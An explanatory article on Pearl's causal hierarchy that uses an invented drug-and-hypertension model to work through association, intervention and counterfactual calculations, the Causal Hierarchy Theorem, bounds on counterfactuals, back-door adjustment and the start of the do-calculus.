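# Pearl's causal hierarchy and simulated intervention in artificial agents

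## The three layers, worked through one example

Pearl's causal hierarchy, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sorts questions about cause and effect into three layers. Layer 1, association, covers what we can infer about one thing from observing another, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. Layer 2, intervention, covers what happens if someone acts, such as whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin. Layer 3, the counterfactual layer, covers what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a headache that went away after I took an aspirin would have gone away without it.

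The distinctions matter in statistics and medicine because researchers often have data from a lower layer than the question they want to answer. They also matter for artificial agents, which need Layer 2 answers to choose between actions and Layer 3 answers to work out what they should have done last time. An agent can look for these answers by acting in its environment and observing what follows, or by setting a variable inside a model and computing the result, without changing anything outside the model. The second method is called simulated intervention, and researchers have proposed several definitions of it without agreeing on one.

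### From do(x) to the ladder

*A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 1994) distinguishes two kinds of conditional probability. The ordinary P(y | x) is the probability of y when someone has observed that X equals x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone deliberately holds X at x. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 1994) treats the "if A were true" of a counterfactual as an outside action that forces A to be true, and shows how to compute probabilities on that reading. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) proposes graphs as a language for combining statistics with what researchers already know about their subject, so that they can check whether their assumptions are enough to work out a causal effect without an experiment.

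Pearl's book *Causality* (2000) presents the three kinds of question as a hierarchy, ranked by how much one has to know to answer them. Its opening chapter, *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, uses the example of a garden sprinkler that runs mostly in the dry seasons. Would the pavement be slippery if we found the sprinkler off (prediction)? Would it be slippery if we made sure the sprinkler was off (intervention)? On a day when the sprinkler is on and the pavement is not slippery, would it have been slippery had the sprinkler been off (counterfactual)? The first two questions differ because finding the sprinkler off is evidence about the season, and so about rain, while switching it off is not. Predictions from observation need only the joint probabilities of the variables. Interventions also need a causal structure, and counterfactuals need some information about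 the exact mechanisms or about the factors the model leaves out.

The hierarchy's popular name, the "ladder of causation", came later, in Pearl and Mackenzie's *The Book of Why* (2018), which labels the rungs seeing, doing and imagining. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest formal treatment and renames the hierarchy the Pearl Causal Hierarchy in his honour. The definitions and example below follow that paper.

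### One model under all three layers

Everything starts from a structural causal model, or SCM. An SCM has four parts:

- a set of background factors U, which the model takes as given and nobody observes;
- a set of variables V, which the model does explain;
- one function for each variable in V;
- a probability distribution P(u) over the background factors.

Each function produces the value of its variable from that variable's direct causes (its "parents") and some of the background factors, written v_i ← f_i(pa_i, u_i). The arrow points to the variable that the mechanism produces. Moving terms from one side to the other leaves an ordinary algebraic equation equivalent, but it changes the meaning of a structural equation. For example, the equations for "disease produces symptom" and "symptom produces disease" may have the same solutions even though they describe different causal mechanisms.

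The functions are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the background factors. If the equations contain no loops, as Bareinboim and colleagues assume, one setting of those factors fixes the value of every variable. Pearl chose deterministic equations partly because Layer 3 concepts such as "the probability that B happened because of A" are undefined in a model whose causal links are themselves probabilities.

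The example concerns an invented drug. There are three variables, each either 0 or 1: a symptom Z (hypertension), treatment with the drug X, and survival Y. There are four background factors, also 0 or 1. U_r is natural resistance to the disease, and U_z, U_x and U_y stand for whatever else affects the symptom, the treatment and survival. The equations are:

- Z = 1 if U_r = 1 and U_z = 1, and otherwise Z = 0.
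- X = 1 if Z = 1 and U_x = 1, or if Z = 0 and U_x = 0. Otherwise X = 0.
- Y = 1 if X = 1 and U_r = 1, or if X = 0 and U_r and U_y are equal. Otherwise Y = 0.

The factors are independent of one another and equal 1 with probability 0.25 for U_r, 0.95 for U_z, 0.9 for U_x and 0.7 for U_y.

A quarter of the patients are resistant. Nearly all of these develop hypertension, and nobody else does. Physicians prescribe the drug to patients with hypertension and withhold it from the rest, except that one time in ten they do the reverse. All resistant patients who take the drug live, compared with 70% of those who don't take it. Among patients who aren't resistant, everyone who takes the drug dies, while 30% of those who don't take it live.

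Four binary factors have sixteen possible settings, and each setting describes a type of patient. The most common type (U_r = 0 and the other three equal to 1) makes up almost 45% of the population. These patients have no resistance and no hypertension, don't get the drug, and die.

Resistance appears in two equations, the one for the symptom and the one for survival. Some definitions of an SCM rule this out. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), for instance, gives each variable its own background factor and assumes that these factors are mutually independent. Bareinboim and colleagues allow shared factors like resistance, which causes the trouble in this example.

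### Layer 1: the drug looks good

To evaluate a Layer 1 quantity, run the equations as they stand for every setting u of the background factors, and add up the probabilities of the settings that produce the event in question:

P(y) = the sum of P(u) over all u for which Y(u) = y.

A conditional probability such as P(y | x) is a ratio of two such sums. The probabilities of the settings in which a patient takes the drug add up to 0.29, and those of the settings in which a patient takes the drug and lives add up to 0.215. Survival among the treated is therefore 0.215 / 0.29, or 0.741. Among the untreated, it is 0.227 / 0.71, or 0.320.

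Anyone with enough hospital records could calculate the same two numbers without knowing the equations. Both are sound predictions. An insurer who learns only that a patient of this hospital took the drug should raise its estimate of that patient's chances. But the predictions alone don't show that the drug caused the difference of 42 percentage points.

### Layer 2: the drug kills on average

The do-operator, written do(x), represents an intervention in the model by replacing the equation for X with the constant x. It leaves every other equation and the distribution of the background factors unchanged. Bareinboim and colleagues trace the idea, which is older than the notation, to econometric work by Trygve Haavelmo in 1943 and by Robert Strotz and Herman Wold, who in 1960 called it "wiping out" an equation. Pearl credits a slide in a 1991 lecture by the philosopher Peter Spirtes, which showed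 how a causal diagram changes when someone manipulates a variable.

A dice game from the same chapter gives a simple example of the operation. Someone rolls two dice out of sight and reports only their sum X and their difference Y. The difference is zero with probability 1/6. If the reported sum is 2, both dice must show a one, so P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. If the reporter instead announces a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the equation for X becomes X ← 2. The announcement then carries no information about the dice, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) = 1/6.

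For a Layer 2 quantity, then, one replaces the equation first and does the adding up afterwards. Write Y_x(u) for the value that Y takes in the modified model for a patient with background factors u. Then

P(y | do(x)) = the sum of P(u) over all u for which Y_x(u) = y.

Suppose a health official orders the drug for everyone. The equation for X becomes X ← 1, and the symptom no longer affects who takes it. A patient then lives exactly when resistant, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.25. If the official bans the drug instead, 70% of the resistant quarter and 30% of the rest live, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.175 + 0.225 = 0.40. Requiring the drug therefore lowers survival by 15 points compared with banning it, even though the observed survival rate was 42 points higher among patients who took it.

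The two results come from the same equations but point in opposite directions because the physicians, by following the symptom, have been giving the drug to the people most likely to live. Treated patients live exactly when they are resistant, so the 0.741 from Layer 1 is the share of resistant patients among the treated. Resistant patients make up 25% of the population and 4.9% of the untreated. Resistance is a confounder, a common cause of an action and its outcome. It leads to the prescription by causing hypertension, and it also helps the patient survive, so the hospital records mix its effect with that of the drug. An analyst who knew which variable causes which could separate the two effects by adjusting for the symptom. The do-operator cuts the link from symptom to prescription, so a treated population is no longer unusually resistant.

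The calculation relies on a substantive assumption about the world, that replacing one equation leaves the others unchanged. Pearl's chapter illustrates this with price controls. When a government fixes a price, the equation for how producers set prices is removed, but the equation for how much consumers buy at a given price remains. However, consumers who expect shortages may hoard, and the model then needs further equations for their expectations. Patients under compulsory treatment with the drug could similarly begin to skip doses, and 0.25 would then still follow from the model but be wrong for the hospital.

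### Layer 3: would the dead have lived?

About 48.3% of the population went without the drug and died. Their relatives may ask whether the drug would have saved them. The probability that it would have is P(Y_1 = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0), where Y_1 is survival under do(X = 1). The terms after the bar describe what happened, while the term before it describes an outcome in a world where these patients took the drug. Layer 2 notation cannot express this because it describes one regime at a time. Bareinboim and colleagues add that no conceivable experiment could sample from this distribution, because nobody can revive these patients and give them the drug.

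A full SCM still determines the answer. A Layer 3 quantity is the total probability of the settings u that satisfy several conditions at once, each evaluated in its own version of the model. Here, u must produce no treatment and death under the original equations, and survival when the equation for X is replaced with X ← 1. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) breaks the computation into three steps.

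*Abduction.* Use the evidence e about the case to update the distribution of the background factors from P(u) to P(u | e).

*Action.* Replace the equation for X with the hypothetical value.

*Prediction.* Run the modified model with the updated distribution and read off the probability of the outcome.

Pearl describes the steps in terms of time. We explain the past (abduction), change the course of history as little as possible (action), and work out what follows (prediction).

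For the untreated patients who died, abduction eliminates twelve of the sixteen settings, because those would have led to treatment or survival. Dividing the probabilities of the remaining four by their total, 0.483, gives the updated distribution.

| Resistance U_r | U_z | U_x | U_y | Share of all patients | Share of the untreated who died | Outcome with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0236 | 0.049 | dies |
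| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4489 | 0.929 | dies |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0034 | 0.007 | lives |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0071 | 0.015 | lives |

The action step sets X to 1. The prediction step then runs each of the four remaining types through the modified equations, with the results in the last column. Only the two resistant types live. Together they make up 0.0105 of the population, and 0.0105 / 0.483 is 0.022, so about one in fifty of these patients would have lived with the drug.

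The action and prediction steps are the same as in the Layer 2 calculation, which gave 0.25, so the difference in the result comes entirely from abduction. A patient who died after the physicians gave them no drug is very probably not resistant, so abduction lowers the share of resistant patients from 25% to 2.2%.

Abduction also makes the background factors dependent on each other. Resistance and U_y are independent in the population, but in the table U_y is 1 for every patient without resistance and 0 for every resistant patient, so either factor determines the other. According to *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (2025), this loss of independence is typical and is one reason why abduction is computationally the hardest of the three steps. An SCM computes outcomes from background factors, while abduction has to infer the background factors from the outcomes. With sixteen rows, this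 only requires crossing out those that don't match the observations. In larger models, the updated distribution usually has no simple formula.

More evidence can change the answer drastically. If the chart of one of the dead records hypertension, the patient was certainly resistant, because only the last row of the table produces that symptom. This patient was also among the few whom the physicians treated against their own rule, and would certainly have lived with the drug. If the chart instead records normal blood pressure, the chance that the patient would have lived with the drug falls to 0.7%. A counterfactual probability therefore depends on the evidence used to describe the case, so two people who have seen different parts of the file can give different probabilities and both be right.

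The calculation uses the patient's death as evidence in the abduction step, then leaves the outcome open again, because whether the patient dies is what it has to determine. Pearl illustrates this with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", which holds Kennedy's death fixed and draws a conclusion about who was responsible. Few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", which imagines history unfolding without Oswald's shot. The first sentence only adds a supposed fact to the evidence, but the second requires a change to the model, because otherwise the supposition would contradict what happened. Pearl remarks that Herbert Simon and Nicholas Rescher came close to his definition of a counterfactual in 1966, but couldn't resolve that contradiction because they had no operation for removing an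 equation.

Some statisticians have doubted that such questions belong in science. In *Causality* Pearl cites Philip Dawid, who in 2000 wanted to restrict statistics to directly testable questions. Pearl replies that a counterfactual is a claim about mechanisms that persist. If the outcome had been reversible, like a headache, the claim that the drug would have worked last time would amount to a prediction about next time, which the patient could test. This is a good answer when the mechanisms persist and the relevant background factors stay the same between occasions. For a single death, the number still depends on the model and can't be checked on that patient.

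### How well did the physicians choose?

The drug is harmful on average, but the physicians prescribed it to only 29% of their patients. Under their choices 44.2% of the population survive, compared with 40% under a ban and 25% under compulsory treatment. No way of allocating the drug could save more than 47.5%, because the other 52.5% are patients without resistance for whom U_y = 1, who die with or without it. Most of the gap between 44.2% and 47.5% comes from the one decision in ten that goes against the symptom.

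Layer 3 explains the success. Among the patients the physicians treated, 74.1% lived, and 59.7% would have lived without the drug. Among those they left untreated, 32.0% lived, and only 4.9% would have lived with it. Bareinboim and colleagues put the untreated survivors' chance of surviving treatment at 0.108, so about nine in ten of them would have died if treated. On average, then, each group got the option that was better for it, which can't be determined from the Layer 2 figures for the whole population.

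Formally, a question belongs to Layer 3 when a single probability refers to two versions of the model at once, whatever the tense of the question. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* describes Layer 2 questions as typically looking forward to the effects of an action not yet taken, and Layer 3 questions as looking back at events that have already occurred. This works as a rule of thumb, but a Layer 3 question need not concern a finished event. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives as its standard Layer 3 quantity the distribution of an outcome under one treatment among people who in fact received another. A physician about to write a prescription could similarly ask how the kind of patients she is inclined to give the drug would fare without it.

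### What the layers classify

Abduction, action and prediction can also answer questions on Layers 1 and 2. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) notes that if the action step is left empty, the procedure answers Layer 1 questions by updating on the evidence and predicting from the unchanged model. If there is no evidence, abduction leaves P(u) as it was, and the other two steps are a Layer 2 calculation. The layers are nested in this sense. In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2018), Pearl gives the example of a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. The shop can ask instead what would happen had the price been twice its current value, so a model that can answer the counterfactual question can also answer the interventional one. The reverse does not hold, and Bareinboim and colleagues prove that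 for almost every SCM, information from the lower layers is not enough to answer every question on the higher ones.

The layers order questions, but the names seeing, doing and imagining make it easy to treat them as an ordering of activities or agents. Tables in the literature encourage the same reading, because they often list a branch of machine learning beside each layer. Bareinboim and colleagues list reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring, beside Layer 2, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* lists multi-armed bandits there, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Pearl and Mackenzie go furthest. They assign owls and the learning machines of their day to the bottom rung, and assign the middle rung to tool users who plan. Even so, their stated criterion, which they take from Alan Turing, is which queries a reasoner can answer.

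The definitions don't specify how to obtain an answer. In the drug example, the 0.25 and the 0.40 belong to Layer 2, "doing", but they came from adding up rows of a table, without giving anyone the drug. A trial that assigned the drug at random to a large enough sample would have produced the same two figures, and Pearl's 2018 article lists both experiment and calculation from a causal model as ways to answer Layer 2 questions. The calculation was easy here only because the equations and the distribution of the background factors were given. Bareinboim and colleagues think there is essentially no hope of obtaining a full SCM in many practical settings. An agent without one has to get its answers from data, from partial knowledge of the causes, or from acting.

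## Why data from one layer do not answer the next

Many different SCMs can produce exactly the same data, so the data rarely identify a single SCM. This matters only when those SCMs imply different answers to the question being asked, because more data of the same kind cannot show which answer is right. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2020, shows that the answers normally differ when the question belongs to a higher layer than the data.

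### The theorem

Layer 2 "collapses" into Layer 1 for a system with true SCM M* if every SCM with the same observed variables that matches M* on all Layer 1 probabilities also matches it on all Layer 2 probabilities. Collapse is defined the same way for any other pair of layers. If a higher layer collapsed into a lower one, an analyst wouldn't need to find the true mechanisms, because any SCM that fitted the lower-layer data would also be right about the higher layer. Correlations would be enough to answer every question about the effects of actions if Layer 2 collapsed into Layer 1, and controlled experiments would be enough to answer every counterfactual question if Layer 3 collapsed into Layer 2.

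Informally, the theorem is that for almost every SCM, no layer collapses into a lower one. Formally, the SCMs for which any collapse occurs form a set of Lebesgue measure zero under a suitable encoding of SCMs. Lebesgue measure extends length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. The encoding groups together SCMs that agree on every Layer 3 probability and represents each group as a point whose coordinates are probabilities.

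A yes-or-no treatment followed by a yes-or-no outcome illustrates these coordinates. The background factors matter only because they determine whether a patient takes the treatment and how that patient's survival would respond to it. A patient may live either way, die either way, live only with the treatment, or live only without it. Combined with taking or not taking the treatment, that makes eight types of patient, and for the purposes of the hierarchy an SCM is a list of their shares. The shares add up to 1, so seven of them can vary freely. Hospital records give the shares of the four combinations of treatment and survival, which also add up to 1, so the records fix three numbers. Perfect trials of compulsory treatment and of a ban fix two more, which gives five equations for seven unknowns.

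A set of measure zero can still contain infinitely many points. A line drawn across a sheet of paper does, but it has no area, so a dart thrown at random hits it with probability zero. Similarly, Bareinboim and colleagues explain that an SCM drawn at random from a smooth distribution has probability zero of having a collapse. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves a version of the theorem for models that group detailed variables into coarser ones, so describing a system in less detail doesn't avoid the problem.

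A corollary of the theorem is that answering questions on one layer requires knowledge from that layer or a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues connect this to "no causes in, no causes out", a slogan of the philosopher Nancy Cartwright.

### Identical records, different effects

Two small models from the same chapter show the gap between Layers 1 and 2. Both describe a treatment X and survival Y, with two independent fair coins, U1 and U2, as background factors, so each of the four combinations of coin values has probability 1/4. In the "inert" model, X = U1 and Y = U2, so the treatment does nothing. In the "helpful" model, X = 1 if U1 and U2 are equal, and Y = 1 if U1 = 1 or if X and U2 are both 1.

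| U1 | U2 | Inert: X | Inert: Y | Inert: Y under do(X = 1) | Helpful: X | Helpful: Y | Helpful: Y under do(X = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each combination of X and Y occurs exactly once in each model, so the two models have the same observed probabilities. Half of the treated and half of the untreated live. An analyst who concluded from these data that the treatment has no effect would be right in the inert model, where P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 1/2, but wrong in the helpful model, where it is 3/4.

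The difference comes from the patients with U1 = 0 and U2 = 1. In the helpful model they die, but would live if treated. They never get the treatment, so the records don't show that it would have helped them. Records from a larger hospital would only give more precise estimates of the same four quarters. A randomised trial would tell the models apart, because three quarters of its treated patients would live in the helpful model and half in the other.

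The same problem arises in the earlier drug example, where even complete hospital records cannot distinguish a drug that lowers survival from one that has no effect. Each of the sixteen patient types either lives or dies under the physicians' choices. In a new SCM, the background factors can determine survival directly, so that every type has the same outcome as before but the drug has no effect. This SCM reproduces the hospital's records in full. Under it, however, 44.2% of the population survive whether the drug is compulsory or banned, while the true figures are 25% if it is compulsory and 40% if it is banned.

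Observational data can also show that two variables are independent given a third, but even this may not determine the effect of an intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues give another pair of models, a forward chain in which X affects Z and Z affects Y, and a backward chain in which Y affects Z and Z affects X. Suppose the starting variable in each chain is a fair coin, and each link copies the previous value but makes an error one time in ten. Both chains then produce the same joint distribution, with X and Y independent given Z. Setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.82 in the forward chain, but leaves that probability at 0.5 in the backward chain.

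### A trial that finds no effect

Suppose researchers run a perfect trial and find that half of the treated patients live, as do half of the untreated patients. This rules out the helpful model but not a "reversing" model, which Bareinboim and colleagues adapt from a construction in Pearl's *Causality*. In the reversing model, X = U1, as in the inert model, but Y = 1 whenever X and U2 are equal.

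| U1 | U2 | X (both models) | Inert: Y | Inert: Y untreated | Inert: Y treated | Reversing: Y | Reversing: Y untreated | Reversing: Y treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The inert and reversing models predict the same hospital records and the same result for every possible trial. But the treatment changes no patient's outcome in the inert model, while in the reversing model it saves half the patients and kills the other half.

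For a patient who took the treatment and died, abduction leaves only the row with U1 = 1 and U2 = 0 in both models. In the inert model, this patient would have died anyway, so P(Y_0 = 1 | X = 1, Y = 0) = 0. In the reversing model, the patient would have lived without the treatment, so the same probability is 1. A court deciding whether the treatment killed this patient would reach opposite conclusions depending on which model it used, and no experiment can distinguish the two models.

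An ordinary bet works the same way as the reversing model. *Causal Inference* (2025) borrows an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. Guessing heads is on average no worse than guessing tails, but on that flip tails would have won you the money.

Mueller and Pearl (2021), in *Personalized Decision Making*, give a medical version with less extreme numbers. In their trial, 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. The drug may affect nobody, or it may save 10% of the population and kill another 10%. A policymaker may regard these possibilities as equivalent, but a patient has reason not to. If the drug also relieved pain, anyone might take a harmless version, but only people in desperate need of relief would take one that kills one person in ten.

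### Why the gaps are general

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, show that any set of observed probabilities fits at least two SCMs that disagree about the effects of actions. They start with an SCM in which background factors fix every variable directly and no variable affects another, as in the hospital model with the useless drug. Such an SCM can reproduce any observed distribution. They then choose a combination that occurs in the data, such as treated patients who died, and build a second SCM in which these patients would have lived without the treatment. Since these patients all took it, the records stay the same, but more patients would survive if the treatment were banned. The two SCMs therefore differ on Layer 2, and the true SCM must disagree with at least one of them. So for any SCM with at least two variables, Layer 1 data cannot determine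 all Layer 2 answers.

Separating Layer 3 from Layer 2 takes more care, because most changes to the equations alter some effect that a trial could detect. The solution is to make two changes that cancel out. In Ibeling and Icard's smallest example, nobody takes the treatment, half the patients would live either way, and the other half would die either way. The two changes swap the treatment responses of a small share ε of the population from each half. Those from the surviving half would now die if treated, and those from the dying half would now live if treated. Overall survival is still one half whether treatment is compulsory or banned, but the share of patients whom the treatment would save has risen from zero to ε. Swapping the responses of the whole population gives the reversing model.

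In Ibeling and Icard's proof, the swap requires that some untreated patients live and some die, and that under treatment some of them would live and some would die. An SCM can violate this condition only if certain probabilities are exactly equal, for example if the share of untreated patients who would die on the drug is exactly zero. Because the exceptions require such exact equalities, they are confined to a set of measure zero.

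Data from one layer can sometimes answer questions at the next. Suppose a fair coin decides who gets a treatment (X), and survival (Y) equals X, so that everyone who gets the treatment lives and everyone else dies. A trial would find 100% survival in the treated arm and 0% in the untreated arm, so every patient must respond to the treatment in the same way. Each treated survivor would therefore have died without it, and Layer 2 data are enough to answer Layer 3 questions in this case. Observational records (Layer 1) alone would still not be enough, because X and Y would match just as perfectly if Y caused X, or if the coin set both.

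Ibeling and Icard prove that researchers cannot, in general, find out by experiment that they are dealing with such an exception. They count a hypothesis as verifiable if some series of tests converges on it when it is true, while keeping the risk of wrongly accepting it below a fixed limit. No assumption that would let researchers infer arbitrary counterfactuals from experiments is verifiable in this sense, even if they can sample from every conceivable experiment. The deterministic treatment shows why. However many patients a trial has, there are survival rates so close to 100% and 0% that the trial would very probably give the same result as with exactly 100% and 0%. With those rates, there may again be patients to swap.

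### How much the lower layers reveal

The theorem is about whether lower-layer data fix an answer exactly, and leaves open how far apart the remaining answers are. For a trial with a binary outcome, the share of people whom the treatment would save has simple limits:

max(0, P(Y_1 = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1)) ≤ P(Y_1 = 1, Y_0 = 0) ≤ min(P(Y_1 = 1), P(Y_0 = 0)).

If 99% of patients live with the treatment and 1% live without it, the share who would live with it and die without it is between 98% and 99%. For a nearly deterministic system, the gap between layers therefore exists but hardly matters in practice. In the trial where half the patients in each arm survived, the same share could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. The inert model gives 0% and the reversing model gives 50%, so they disagree as much as the data allow.

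Adding observational records to a trial can tighten the limits, as Mueller and Pearl show using bounds that Jin Tian and Pearl derived in 2000. In their example trial, about 49% of patients survive with a drug and 21% without it, for men and women alike. In a later survey, 70% of each sex choose to take the drug. Among those who avoid it, 70% of each sex survive, but among those who take it, 70% of the men survive and only 27% of the women.

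According to the trial, 51% of all men would die if they took the drug. Men who chose it and died make up 21% of all men, so the other 30% must come from men who avoided it. Exactly 30% of men avoided it, so all of them would have died on the drug. The same subtraction shows that no man who chose the drug would have lived without it. The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%. Among women, those who chose the drug and died already account for all the deaths the trial implies, so the drug would have killed none of the women who avoided it. It saves 28% of women and harms none. The trial alone showed no difference between the sexes.

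This calculation assumes that people respond to the drug the same way whether they choose it or a trial assigns it to them. It gives exact answers only because Mueller and Pearl picked figures that satisfy the exceptional equalities. With more typical figures, the records may narrow the range of possible answers without determining a single value.

The hospital example is more typical. The relatives asked whether the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, and the full SCM gave a probability of 2.2%. Suppose an analyst has only the records of treatment and survival and the results of perfect trials. If everyone were treated, 25% of the population would live. Patients who in fact took the drug and lived make up 21.5%, so the other 3.5% are untreated patients who would live with the drug, but the data don't show how many of them died without it. Untreated patients who died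 make up 48.3% of the population, so the probability the relatives asked for could be anywhere from 0 to 7.2%. If the analyst also knows every patient's blood pressure, the range narrows to between 1.5% and 3.8%.

Even here, the analyst can answer some Layer 3 questions exactly without the equations. For example, 59.7% of the patients whom the physicians treated would have lived without the drug. Under a ban, 40% of the population would live. That 40% includes the 22.7% who in fact went untreated and lived, so the remaining 17.3% took the drug but would have lived without it. They make up 59.7% of everyone treated, who are 29% of the population. The corollary is therefore a claim about whole layers, because lower-layer data can answer some questions on a higher layer but almost never all of them.

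### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns data used without assumptions about the mechanisms, and assumptions can eliminate the rival SCMs. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore warn against reading it as a general impossibility result about causal inference. In *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, Shpitser and Pearl (2008) assume a diagram of what causes what and work out exactly which effects of actions then follow from observational data and which counterfactuals follow from experiments. If an assumption is used to predict the effect of an action from observational data, a trial can at least check the prediction. Assumptions used to infer counterfactuals from trials are harder to justify, because of Ibeling and Icard's result about verification.

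More computing power doesn't help either, because the records of the inert and helpful models don't contain the information that separates the two. The difficulty of reasoning within each layer is a different subject. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2025) studies one such problem, deciding whether any SCM satisfies a given set of statements.

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves that the hierarchy theorem still applies to SCMs whose equations are neural networks, even though sufficiently large networks can approximate any function. The paper also proves that for every SCM there is a network model of this kind that matches it on all three layers. But training on observational data makes the network model match the true SCM only on Layer 1, and many network models that match it there predict different effects of interventions.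 The training data therefore don't determine which of these models matches the true SCM on all three layers.

These results depend on what the training data contain. In the theorem, Layer 1 data are samples of the variables taken when nobody intervenes. Xia and colleagues point out that an agent may also be able to intervene and collect data from higher layers. They quote Pearl's claim that deep-learning systems without a causal model will never answer questions about interventions "as long as they use only rung-one data". A network trained on medical journals uses more than rung-one data, because the journals report the results of trials. Those reports contain Layer 2 information about the drugs, even though the network hasn't intervened itself. The theorem doesn't determine how much of that information the network learns to use.

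## What a causal model adds to data

A hospital doesn't need a causal model to find out how many of its patients would survive compulsory treatment. It can toss a coin for each patient in a large sample and give the drug to those who get heads. Bareinboim and colleagues describe such a trial as replacing the equation for X with a source of randomness unrelated to any other variable. In the drug example, the trial would give the two Layer 2 figures, 25% and 40%, even if the researchers didn't know that resistance exists and never measured anyone's blood pressure.

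They would still be making assumptions. *Causal Inference* names two standard ones: the treatment comes in only one version, and no patient's treatment affects another patient's outcome. A vaccine can violate the second because it may also protect people who haven't had it. But neither assumption describes how the disease works, so it is too strong to say that Layer 2 questions always require a causal model.

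Researchers need some causal knowledge to apply the result to another setting. In the first hospital, 23.75% of patients have hypertension. Suppose a second hospital reports 47.5%. If this is because half of its patients are resistant, half would survive compulsory treatment. If it is because of a salty local diet, which also raises blood pressure in people without resistance, the resistant share may still be 25%, and then only 25% would survive. The first hospital's trial is the same in both cases, so to use it, researchers have to know which part of the model differs between the hospitals.

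### Adjusting for the symptom

Without a trial, the hospital can get both figures from its records if it knows enough about what causes what. A causal diagram expresses this knowledge with a node for each observed variable and an arrow from A to B if A appears in the equation for B. A dashed double-headed arrow joins two variables if their equations share a background factor or depend on correlated ones. The diagram leaves out the form of the equations and the probabilities of the background factors.

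In the drug example, arrows run from the symptom Z to the treatment X and from X to survival Y. A dashed arrow joins Z and Y, because resistance affects both. The missing arrows represent the model's assumptions. For instance, the absence of a dashed arrow between X and Y means that no hidden factor directly affects both the physicians' decision and the patient's survival.

A "back-door path" is a path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. It can make treatment and survival go together even if the drug does nothing. The only one here leads from X back to the symptom, and from there through resistance to survival. According to the back-door criterion, an analyst can adjust for a set of variables Z if X affects none of them and if holding them fixed blocks every back-door path. Then

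P(y | do(x)) = the sum over z of P(y | x, z) P(z).

Blood pressure meets both conditions, so the analyst compares treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure, then weights the result at each level by that level's share of the whole population.

| Blood pressure | Share of all patients | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 0.2375 | 1 | 0.7 |
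| Normal | 0.7625 | 0.0164 | 0.3066 |

This gives 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25 for compulsory treatment and 0.2375 × 0.7 + 0.7625 × 0.3066 = 0.40 for a ban. Every number in the table comes from the hospital's records. The misleading 0.741 from Layer 1 averages the same two survival rates for treated patients, but with the wrong weights, because it uses the share of treated patients who have hypertension (73.7%) instead of the share of all patients who do (23.75%).

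Some patients with normal blood pressure are resistant (the 1.64% who survive treatment in that group), but the analyst doesn't need to measure resistance. Among patients with the same blood pressure, the physicians' departures from their rule are unrelated to resistance, so they work like a small trial. If the physicians had always followed the rule, the records would contain no treated patients with normal blood pressure, and the analyst couldn't fill in that cell of the table.

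The adjustment can also predict the result of an untried policy. If the physicians treated every patient with hypertension and nobody else, 47.1% of all patients would survive (0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.3066). The overall survival rate in each arm of a trial wouldn't be enough to calculate this.

These results depend on the diagram being correct. The earlier rival SCM, in which the drug has no effect, produces the same records, so adjustment gives 0.25 and 0.40 there too. Both are wrong, because 44.2% would survive under either policy. In that SCM, the factor behind the physicians' exceptions also affects survival directly, which adds a dashed arrow between X and Y and leaves a back-door path open. To rule out this SCM, the analyst needs to know something about how the physicians decide. For example, adjustment would fail if they made exceptions for patients who looked unusually strong, but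 not if the exceptions were clerical errors.

### The do-calculus

Adjustment is one way to turn a question about actions into a calculation from records. Pearl's do-calculus, from 1995, is a general method for finding such calculations. It consists of three rules for rewriting expressions, and the analyst checks on the diagram whether each rule applies:

- Rule 1 permits adding or dropping an observation that carries no further information about the outcome.
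- Rule 2 permits exchanging do(z) for the observation that Z equals z, if no open back-door path connects Z with the outcome.
- Rule 3 permits adding or dropping an intervention that has no effect on the outcome.

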